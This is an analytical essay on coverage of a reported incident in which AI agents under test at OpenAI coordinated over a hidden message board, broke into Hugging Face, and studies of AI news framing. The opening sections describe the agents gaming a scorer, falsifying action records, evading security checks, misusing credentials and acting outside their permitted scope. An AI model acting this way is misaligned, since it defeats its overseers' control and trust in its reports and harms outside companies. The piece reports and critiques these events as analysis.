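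The board was therefore secret in the sense that the people in charge did not know about it, but the agents did little to hide it. In its searches, METR found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples were bland, misleading descriptions attached to malicious files. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small, obvious tests of this. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. Cotra points out that a human reviewer might have to rely on the same records, so the same trick could have deceived people too.

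A New York Times columnist, in a piece La Nación published in Spanish as *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana* ("Let's stop talking about AI as if it were human"), objects to the words "secret" and "covert". The columnist argues that some language models wrote text and others used it as prompts, as such models do, and that OpenAI simply hadn't realised they could make a message board. The point about prompts is a good one. METR also acknowledges that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, and reports a researcher's remark that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But a channel can be secret even if its users aren't being cunning, and this one was, because OpenAI's test depended on keeping the agents apart and its staff did not know they were in contact.

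Most of the messages were in a kind of English shorthand. Entries on the board had a length limit, and the agents joined words with underscores and left out whatever they could. The first message on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that nothing else in the program used the faulty part's output and that the agent wanted suggestions. An agent that returned to find another had covered for it posted "thanks_D_takeover". The length limit may not fully explain the shorthand, because the agents' reasoning text was also clipped ("Need decide", "Team asks test"). Training may have favoured a terse style, much as it let the wording of Facebook's bots drift in 2017, but METR did not study the training.

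The board held about 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual marker, and about 87% of these were fragments of files that the agents had split up to post. The fragments look like random characters, so someone who saw only the raw data could have mistaken them for an alien code. The files were in ordinary formats, however, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 it identified. The other messages, around 63,000, were in the shorthand. Near the end, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents also began to use cryptographic signatures, which show who wrote a message and leave the text readable.

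The investigators could read the messages but found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. At first they took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some large project, and they learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The agents also had their own jargon. For example, "poisoned" described an agent that had already seen its flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it for that. A METR colleague's remark that the swarm had its "own dialect" is a fair description of this jargon, provided "dialect" isn't taken to mean a new language.

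### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

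OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The private version of the report had more than a hundred word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. In a footnote, the investigators write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions.

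Their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the data is a more serious problem for anyone studying how the story was worded. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents, or made them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Some of the drama in the account could have come from these summaries, before any journalist saw it.

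### Patel's "agent civilizations"

Patel published his essay on 29 August, after spending three days on METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 38-page one. He wanted to tell the story "in plain English". In his version, three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell at OpenAI within three months, each emerging from the remains of the one before, while people remained "more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy". The first was the messaging during training, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's systems. METR examined only the second in detail.

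The essay mostly agrees with METR on technical matters. Patel explains the impossible tasks and the check that didn't exist more clearly than the investigators do. The essay goes wrong when he attributes feelings to the agents or gives them a place in history.

| Patel's wording | METR's account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agents formed a "civilization" | Agents divided up work, set rules and created personal mailboxes over about four days | The coordination is confirmed; the label is Patel's |
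| Agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found the board | Agents "expressed great excitement", in lines such as "OH MY GOD!" | Turns an expression into a feeling |
| To the agents, the early hours "probably felt" like a week of failure | No finding about experience | Speculation |
| PHASEONE10841 was delighted by the brotherhood "it had created" | The agent apparently thought the others had discovered messaging by themselves | Contradicted |
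| PHASEONE[big] was the Alexander the Great of the second civilization | It directed much of the work on fooling the scorer but was not a main coordinator of the attack | Misleading about who led the attack |

To show the delight of PHASEONE10841, Patel quotes a line that begins with the word "Excitement" in square brackets. That word comes from the investigators' summary of a passage they were not allowed to print in full, not from the agent. METR prints the line in curly brackets, which it uses to mark a paraphrase.

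The story changed further as others retold it. On 30 August the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) called it "the craziest thing I've ever read" and wrote that the first AI "society" had "basically talked itself to death". By METR's account, the traffic caused an outage, but the messages disappeared because OpenAI's staff replaced the service. Bregman also wrote that some agents had set up probes of the scorer knowing that they would lose their own score, whereas METR describes only a risk of failure. He quoted an agent as saying "it's altruistic to do it", but this is another of METR's paraphrases.

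Talk of sacrifice began before Patel's essay. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces a post, made no later than 28 August, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, described agents as "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. METR uses the term "self-risking experiments" for cases where an agent tried something that might end its run or make it fail its task, so that others could learn from the result. The agents themselves used the words "sacrifice" and "permadeath", and some pressured others to go through with these experiments.

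Many of the volunteers had little to lose, however, because they were near the end of their computing budget or considered themselves poisoned. Before agreeing, one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed probing the scorer removed its own probe minutes before submitting, because it judged that the benefit did not justify the risk to its task. According to the column in La Nación, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. That description fits some of these agents much better than others.

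"Swarm" is easier to defend. It implies many agents acting together, and METR also uses it, in quotation marks. "Rogue" is more ambiguous. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About* that a swarm of agents "went rogue and hacked another company". If "rogue" means that the agents did things they had no permission to do, METR's findings support it. The word can also suggest that the agents had abandoned their task and turned on their makers. METR's evidence is against that reading, since the agents were trying to get a passing score on OpenAI's test.

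### The objections

In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that the word "civilization" invites readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that these exist. She prefers OpenAI's own explanation, which combines reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), extreme persistence and unauthorised communication, none of which requires loyalty or a fear of death. She thinks the danger is real but blames people for the failures. Her main concern is that calling the agents "conspiring" and "rogue" makes it easy to forget that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards and, by its own admission, had seen warning signs months earlier.

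Olson's column also contains errors. She dates the attacks on Hugging Face from May to late July. According to METR, agents first found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and lost their access on 13 July, while the unauthorised messaging went back to May. She also quotes a line from Patel's essay as "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice". In METR's fuller version, the gut feeling was not to throw away the remaining budget, and the case for sacrifice came from a calculation of the total benefit. Whoever shortened the line reversed its meaning by attributing the case for sacrifice to gut feeling.

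Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" on X. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the core of Seth's post and endorses it. Seth argues that the wording distracts from the lax testing arrangements that allowed the attack, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the ground that agents might die or suffer. He holds that agents experience nothing and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The post had 1.3 million views by 3 September, so in this case the correction also reached a wide audience.

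Seth's comparison with water is weaker than the rest of his case. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their written instructions were to use only the specified weakness. The behaviour came from training, and engineers can't find it by reading the program, as they can with ordinary software. Seth also denies that agents "assume" or "think" anything, which makes it hard to state METR's central finding that the agents kept working to fool a scorer that existed only in their predictions.

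In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (22 October 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli reports that the Associated Press warned journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency recommended explaining what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli adds that reporters who borrow the companies' humanising language help to remove accountability for design flaws. She compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. Unlike the agents, which used other people's credentials, the child was a guest using the hotel's password. She also credits the child with "a ton of motivation", the sort of trait the Associated Press rule forbids reporters to attribute to an agent.

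Plain technical language can also mislead. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes with approval, wrote that the agents had "literally just" written text files and directory names to a shared drive, and had found Hugging Face's keys in public. Both statements have some basis, but his summary makes it easy to miss that the agents then got much deeper into Hugging Face's systems. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* praises Patel's essay as an explanation but rejects its analogy. It argues that the agents were only making the best use of their computing budgets to pursue their assigned goal. That account is wrong, because some agents gave up a large remaining budget to help other agents with other tasks.

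Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went furthest in this direction. He wrote on 25 October that later reporting had shown the agents to be poorly restricted rather than "cheating" or "hacking", and blamed the panic on a readiness to accept the industry's own story uncritically. The agents were poorly restricted, but they also broke into a company's servers and wrote in their reasoning that this was out of scope, which is hacking even if the restrictions were weak. His complaint about the industry's influence is stronger, since OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see and print.

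Other commentators used the episode to make their own arguments. *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (The Blaze, 2026) treated the quarrel as a symptom of American cultural decline, a habit that Garland associates with moral panics, and recommended thinking about sin and salvation. In *Are AI Agents forming "civilizations" or is this just a psy op?* (2026), the host of This Week in Startups called the framing deliberate publicity and thought it inflammatory enough that someone might attack a data centre. The text of an essay cannot reveal whether its framing was meant as publicity, but the prediction of an attack shows how a story about machines can direct hostility at the buildings and companies behind them.

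### The case for describing goals

The critics' strongest opponents are the investigators, who had read far more of the transcripts than anyone else outside OpenAI. METR writes that agents coordinated, delegated, recruited, pressed one another to keep commitments and knew they were out of scope. These terms summarise thousands of recorded actions. An account without them would be less accurate, and would probably make the attack sound like a series of unrelated malfunctions. Before she saw the data, Cotra had pictured something like that, with a few agents breaking out separately. She had also read press reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, and suspected the reports were garbled. They were correct, though her scepticism was reasonable after so many false alarms.

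Cotra calls the attack a "major warning shot", meaning an event that reveals a danger before it causes its worst harm. Writing for herself, not METR, she says five things surprised her: the scale, the amount of illicit messaging, the agents' actual goals, their willingness to take risks for one another, and their attempts to falsify records. The agents communicated in several places besides the main board, at least two of them on the open internet. She found the event far more severe than any other misalignment incident on public record. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

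The comparison with earlier incidents is well supported, since neither the false alarms of 2017 nor Moltbook involved hundreds of agents working together for days on an intrusion. Cotra's figure of 50% for how close the event came to a takeover is less well supported. She offers it as a feeling, there is no scale for measuring it, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have gone on to do something more harmful. People can accept every finding in the report and still disagree with her figure.

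Others defend the human vocabulary because it is useful. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, accepts that one can describe the agents as algorithms conditioned by their training data. But he argues that someone who thinks of them as broadly human-like will expect alliances, hierarchies, persuasion and refusals, and so will predict their behaviour better. In a post that Hurley quotes, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of the dangers of "insufficient anthropomorphism", arguing that people who think of these systems as tools will assume they are more passive and stupid than they are. A few days earlier, his colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh had called for researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide". An OpenAI researcher known as roon thought "agent civilization" was an apt term, while the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted that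 the technology is a tool. Hurley concludes that a person's employer does not predict which side they take.

Goedecke's argument is strong, but the comparison with humans also fails in important ways. Among 1,200 people told to work alone, some would probably report the others, and some would benefit from the group without contributing. METR found no agent that reported anything to a human, and saw little sign of free-riding. A security team that expected the agents to behave like human conspirators might have waited for one of them to report the others.

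Shalizi offers a different account in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay written with a co-author for the Economist. It compares language models to the oral poets who composed epics by recombining stock characters and situations. On this view, the models have absorbed an enormous store of written culture and can act out its patterns in the world. That would explain, without assuming that they felt devotion, why agents in difficulty wrote about a collective and its sacrifices. Researchers gave a similar explanation for the talk of secrecy on Moltbook, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what they wrote about. They set up their channel without a prompt about secrecy and kept using it for days. Nobody questioned them about it at the time, and METR had no access to the main model afterwards, so it is unknown whether they would have denied it.

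### Goals without feelings

Much of the dispute comes from confusing claims about the agents' goals with claims about their experiences. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, they should have lost interest if they learned nothing useful, and METR saw something like this happen. PHASEONE[big] was pursuing the possibility that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seems to have turned away from the attack. But no observation in the report could confirm or refute the claim that the agents were "giddy", because a model trained on human writing can produce "OH MY GOD!" whether or not it feels anything.

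People make this distinction easily in other cases. Goedecke points out that one can say Amazon "wants" something even if no individual at the company wants it. The columnist in La Nación says that a dog loves its owner without thinking of that love in human terms. It helps a chess player to assume that a program is trying to attack the king. Seth is right that Patel's essay goes further and makes claims about time, frustration and death. But Seth's list of forbidden words treats "giddy", which implies a feeling, the same way as "assumed", which need only mean that the agents acted as though a check existed.

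Blame is likewise a separate question from wording. Saying what the agents were trying to do does not excuse OpenAI, just as saying that a dog was after a neighbour's dinner does not excuse the owner who left the gate open. An owner who knew the dog was determined is more to blame. OpenAI had trained a highly persistent model, gave it tasks that were often impossible, and restarted the tests three days after agent traffic had brought down the shared service. These facts count against the company, and they are easier to understand once the reader knows what the agents were trying to achieve. Readers who see the word "conspiracy" in a headline may blame the company less, but the critics offered no measurements of this. The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, which probably did more to keep attention on the agents than any choice of verb.

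Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with Seth on style and wants such events written up like air-crash reports. A sentence in that style might read: "About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face together to learn how the test would be scored; OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and a few days earlier had found a security hole in the service they shared." This names the company and the agents' purpose but leaves out feelings. An editor who applied the Associated Press rule strictly might cut the purpose too, and many readers would then assume, as Cotra first did, that the agents were there to steal the answers.

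## What studies of news coverage have measured

To find out whether alarm dominates AI news, researchers have to collect dramatic and dull articles alike and code them all by the same rules. The episodes people remember for their striking headlines, such as Facebook's chatbots, Moltbook and the Hugging Face attack, cannot show how common such stories are, because hardly anyone remembers the ordinary AI articles from the same weeks. Two hundred articles about bots with a secret language would seem like a lot to anyone following the story, but they would be less than 1% of the 31,252 AI articles in one recent sample.

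Four large studies come close to this topic. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covered thirty years of the New York Times. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched the news of six countries for reports of harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mapped the words newspapers and Twitter users apply to AI. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how news sites, research institutions and social media users present language models in health.

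| Study | Material | Period | Result that bears on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | More than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times | 1986 to 2016 | Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one |
| Allaham and colleagues | 31,252 online articles from six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 40% reported some negative impact of AI |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets | 2018 to mid-2024 (tweets to April 2023) | Newspapers leaned towards products and components, Twitter towards social issues |
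| Zhou and colleagues | 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about health | December 2022 to December 2024 | Mostly positive, and increasingly so |

All four samples end before 2025, so they don't cover Moltbook or the Hugging Face attack.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz started with more than 3 million articles and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also ticked any hopes and fears it expressed, such as the fear of losing control of AI.

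Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. From 2009, the number of AI articles rose steeply, with optimistic and pessimistic articles both increasing. A regular reader would therefore have seen far more pessimistic articles in 2015 than in 2005, even though the balance of the coverage had hardly changed.

The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period, but it started very low. There were only 231 mentions in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs.

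Because there were so few cases, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. They checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but also lost 41% of the correct labels. If the workers made errors at the same rate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. These mistakes would affect the trend only if the workers made more of them on recent articles than on old ones.

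Smaller studies from the following years examined somewhat different questions. Allaham and colleagues cite Chuan, Tsai and Cho's 2019 study of American newspapers as one of the few to deal explicitly with risks and one of several to record a sharp rise in AI coverage. They also report that Roe and Perkins, who studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023, found no evidence of strong polarisation. That finding doesn't establish how alarming the headlines were, because left-wing and right-wing newspapers can publish equally alarming ones.

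Gilardi and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, examined the volume and sentiment of AI news and proposed four competing narratives. Three concern existential risk, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. The fourth, effective accelerationism, favours developing AI as fast as possible.

### How much recent news is about harm

Allaham and colleagues found their articles by searching a global news database for 40 keywords. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarise the negative effects, and sort each one into a category of risk. GPT-4o identified an effect, good or bad, in 67% of the articles. The researchers read 300 random articles themselves and found an effect in 77% of them, so the model probably missed some harms too.

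Other features of the study raise the 40% figure. Nine of the keywords came from a database of AI failures, which biases the sample towards bad news. An article also counted if it mentioned a single harm, even if it was otherwise a positive piece about a new product. The 40% is therefore the share of articles that mentioned any harm, and the share that were alarming as a whole must be smaller.

Most of the harms reported also had little to do with AI systems conspiring. Among American articles that reported a harm, 37.3% mentioned social, economic or environmental damage, and 31.1% mentioned people misusing AI. 20.0% mentioned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to secret coordination. That category's share was no higher than 21.4% in any country, so articles in it made up at most about 8.5% of the whole sample.

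Even within that category, left-leaning American outlets mostly complained that AI systems were unreliable, for instance that ChatGPT "relies on crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity. Those right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, though, and the researchers don't say how many stories of each kind they found.

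The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles on their final list, partly because many of the rest were behind paywalls. The full range of coverage could be calmer than this sample if free sites rely more on dramatic stories to attract visitors, or darker if subscription newspapers devote more space to long investigations of AI companies.

Anthis and colleagues used a program to find the themes. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear with, and then looks for clusters. The researchers labeled each cluster after reading its nearest words. Their labels included "Smart Home", "Cancer", "Vacuums" and "Existential Risk". The nearest words in the "Existential Risk" cluster, which came from Twitter, were "take_over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out".

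This shows how much of the conversation about AI has nothing to do with catastrophe, but it measures alarm poorly. "Utopia" and "destroy" fall into the same cluster, and an article that ridicules the idea of an AI takeover uses much the same vocabulary as one that predicts it. The researchers describe the clusters as building blocks that people combine for their own purposes, so an entrepreneur can connect computer chips with an industrial revolution while a critic connects them with fear.

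The health study gives the least support to the idea that alarm is widespread. Zhou and colleagues found that coverage mostly concerned single cases and seldom explained how language models generate text. The risks mentioned usually involved wrong information. But health is an unusually hopeful subject for AI, so the result can't be generalized to all AI news.

Up to 2024, alarm was a regular part of AI news but did not dominate it. Long averages could still hide short outbursts, which the theory of moral panics predicts. Nearly every AI headline in one week of January 2023 could have been frightening without changing a 34-month average much. Researchers would have to count articles day by day to detect such a week, and they would need new counts for 2026.

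### Measuring anthropomorphism with missing words

Counting fears also misses how a text describes machines. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures anthropomorphism without a list of anthropomorphic words. The method removes the machine's name from a sentence and uses RoBERTa, a language model built to fill in missing words, to estimate the probability of various pronouns in the gap. In English, "he" and "she" normally refer to people and "it" to things, so the probabilities indicate whether the rest of the sentence reads as though it were about a person.

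score = ln (probability of "he", "she", "him" or "her" / probability of "it" or "its")

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means the human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human ones are about 2.7 times as likely. A longer text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to write that a model's performance is poor in some setting instead of saying that it "struggles". A similar pair of sentences, with invented probabilities, would score as follows.

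| Sentence with the machine removed | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "___ struggles with long questions." | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.1 |
| "___ performs poorly on long questions." | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | −2.1 |

Both sentences describe the same failure, but "struggles" suggests someone making an effort. Real sentences about software usually score far below zero. In a random sample that the researchers used to test the measure, the average score was −3.28, which means the non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as the human ones.

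The researchers applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, and to 13,719 headlines, with their opening lines, from news articles that cited such papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at the papers the articles cited, so a tendency for journalists to pick papers with the most humanlike language does not explain it.

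There is good evidence that news headlines anthropomorphize AI more than the abstracts of research papers do, but it doesn't show that journalists cause all of the difference. Abstracts are formal and cautious by convention, while headlines are short and meant to attract readers, so some of the difference may come from the format. Comparing headlines with paper titles or press releases would help to separate these causes. The abstracts had also become more anthropomorphic over about fifteen years, while the headlines showed no clear trend.

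The measure can score a sceptical article as more anthropomorphic than a credulous one. One of its high-scoring examples is a news sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think", because the surrounding words are ones people normally use about each other. A low-scoring example describes AI models that can mimic human cognition.

The main comparison also covered only sentences containing "algorithm", "system", "model", "network" or one of four similar terms. The list left out "bot", "robot" and "agent", so the comparison would have missed a headline like the New York Post's "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". The scores also do not measure fear, and a sentence like "AI system learns to comfort lonely patients" would probably score well above average.

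### Where the distortion enters

A research result may pass through a paper, a press release, an article and a headline before most readers see it. The best evidence on that chain comes from medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press releases did. This suggests that some of the errors blamed on reporters were already in the university's press release. The study was observational, though, so press officers and reporters may have exaggerated exciting results independently.

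The same comparison is harder to make for AI. Researchers can check a health story against a journal article, and typical distortions, such as turning a correlation into a cause, are easy to define. In AI, one company may write the paper, the announcement and the only account of what its system did, and some episodes had no paper. The disputed claims also tend to be about motives, which a table of results doesn't settle.

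| Case | Wording at the source | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | The paper said that the bots had "learnt to deceive", and Facebook's blog post said that they had developed their own language | Summaries turned a design choice into a shutdown, and headlines then added panic |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | The paper claimed a "hidden vocabulary", and Giannis Daras, one of its two authors, announced a "secret language" on Twitter | Headlines repeated "secret language", and one added a mention of Skynet |
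| GibberLink, 2025 | ElevenLabs advertised "AI's secret language" | Headlines presented an advertised demonstration as unsettling |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Screenshots of posts, some of which led back to people selling apps | Outlets called the discussions spontaneous |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | METR reported that agents "expressed great excitement" | Dwarkesh Patel's essay made them "giddy", and others retold his version |

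In 2017, 2022 and 2025, part of the misleading language came from the people who made or studied the system. Such wording is common in research. Cheng and colleagues found that verbs such as "fool", "mislead", "deceive", "hide" and "plan" are typical of highly anthropomorphic sentences in abstracts. A reporter who writes that a program deceived somebody may be accurately repeating what the abstract says.

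The false story that Facebook shut down its bots arose differently, as outlets rewrote each other's summaries. Better press releases would have done little to prevent it.

### Newsrooms and the hunt for clicks

The most familiar explanation for alarming coverage is that fear attracts readers. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode attacks American coverage from September 2026. That coverage centred on Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and warned that AI might kill everyone. Bode argues that doomsday stories let news outlets "chase clicks" without challenging wealth and power, and that they crowd out reporting on pollution, damage to workers and political corruption.

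If he is right, headlines should be more dramatic than the articles beneath them, because headlines attract the clicks. The 2017 coverage fits this prediction, since some articles stated in their text that the researchers had not been worried. The AnthroScore results also fit, although they concern humanlike language rather than fear.

The wish for clicks doesn't explain why outlets would choose fear over hope. A cure for cancer also attracts readers, and for thirty years the New York Times published far more optimism about AI than pessimism. A direct test would need click counts for alarming and hopeful versions of the same headline. Bode offers no measurements, and he blames the technology industry at least as much as the press. He also concedes that a series of break-ins by AI agents had prompted Coxon's warning, so the coverage had some basis besides newsrooms' desire for traffic.

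### Insiders as sources and the inverted panic

AI researchers have long been a source of alarming news. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the fear of losing control with a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on their own research. Horvitz was close to that debate, having co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI. Their paper notes that AI coverage rose sharply after a front-page story about the panel's meeting, so Horvitz had helped to create some of the coverage he measured.

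Luccioni and LaCroix base a much broader argument on the role of insiders. They argue that the people raising the alarm about AI are the heads, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are warning about a product they sell, whereas in a classic moral panic the alarm comes from outside authorities. They say the fear is directed at an imaginary, humanlike version of that product rather than at a group of people.

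Luccioni and LaCroix think AI companies gain in several ways from warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. Such warnings imply that the technology is extremely powerful, and therefore valuable. Fear can win support for licences and other costly rules that large companies can afford but small rivals cannot. It also draws attention away from present conflicts over electricity, water, labour and copyright. In their view, even protesters can help the industry by treating "AI" as one powerful agent and overlooking the specific companies and programs behind it.

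The paper quotes six headlines as evidence that catastrophe has become prominent in the news. Three of them attribute the warning to Sam Altman, Anthropic or "researchers". These examples show that insiders do supply alarming stories, but they were picked by hand, so they can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require recording whom each article in a large sample quotes. The studies of the New York Times and of six countries' news coded what the articles said about AI, but not who was speaking.

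Insiders may be reporting what they observe, even if they have a commercial interest in the danger they describe. They see new systems months before anyone else. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could not have discovered the behaviour by testing a public product. Investigators from outside the company then confirmed the coordination, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing.

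The earlier episodes also fit the inverted pattern poorly. In 2017, Facebook's researchers spent days denying that their bots were dangerous, and Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk irresponsible. The person who traced the Moltbook screenshots worked for an institute best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. If alarm were useful to everyone who promotes the idea of powerful AI, neither Facebook nor the institute would have had a reason to calm people down.

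Luccioni and LaCroix treat promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as complementary ways for the industry to justify itself. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test because almost anything a chief executive says about powerful AI will count in its favour. A warning that harms the company's own interests, or that outsiders can check, is better evidence of sincerity than a vague remark about the distant future. Even proof that a company profits from a warning wouldn't show whether the warning is true. Critics who call the reaction a panic also need an estimate of the danger, which they can't get from a company's motives.

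Many of the worries that AI professionals described in 57 interviews with Anthis and colleagues in 2021 and 2023 were ordinary ones. One manager, talking about how quickly her skills were going out of date, said that the new generation of models "scares the heck out of me". Another participant expected the market to reward ethical AI. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn events, so the interviews can't show how common each view is, but they cast doubt on whether the executives and scientists who appear in headlines speak for everyone in the industry.

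### Accounts seeking attention

Moltbook is the clearest case of alarm that began with individuals on social media, including people with apps to sell. Newspapers then reported on the alarm and amplified it.

It is less clear that social media are more alarmist than newspapers in general. Anthis and colleagues found that Twitter gave relatively more space to social issues, while newspapers gave more to components and products. But those social issues included European law and bias as well as existential risk. The tweets also came only from verified accounts, which excluded most anonymous accounts that post to get attention.

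Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their newspaper paragraphs and used it to look for the fear of losing control in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015. The trend resembled the one in the New York Times. Reddit users may have been reacting to the newspaper, or users and journalists may both have been reacting to the same events and public figures. Yearly data are too coarse to show which trend came first.

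Zhou and colleagues found that TikTok and Reddit posts about AI models and health were less likely to mention any risks than news articles and press releases were. The posts also varied more in emotional tone and in how human they made the models seem.

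## Experiments on readers: what alarming framing and corrections do to beliefs

Someone who has read ten frightening stories about AI is probably more worried about it than someone who has read none. The stories may have caused the worry, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to click on such stories, and pollsters can't easily separate the two explanations. Adjusting for age, education and politics helps only with differences the pollster asked about.

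An experimenter can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people are already worried about AI. If a coin toss decides whether each person reads an alarming article or a neutral one, each group will include about 200 of the worried people. The groups will also be roughly equal in every other respect, including traits nobody has measured. If 50% of one group and 42% of the other then say they are worried, the articles are the likely reason, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

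### Headlines about extinction

Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix say that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

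Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would look significant by luck at the usual 5%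 threshold.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
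| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

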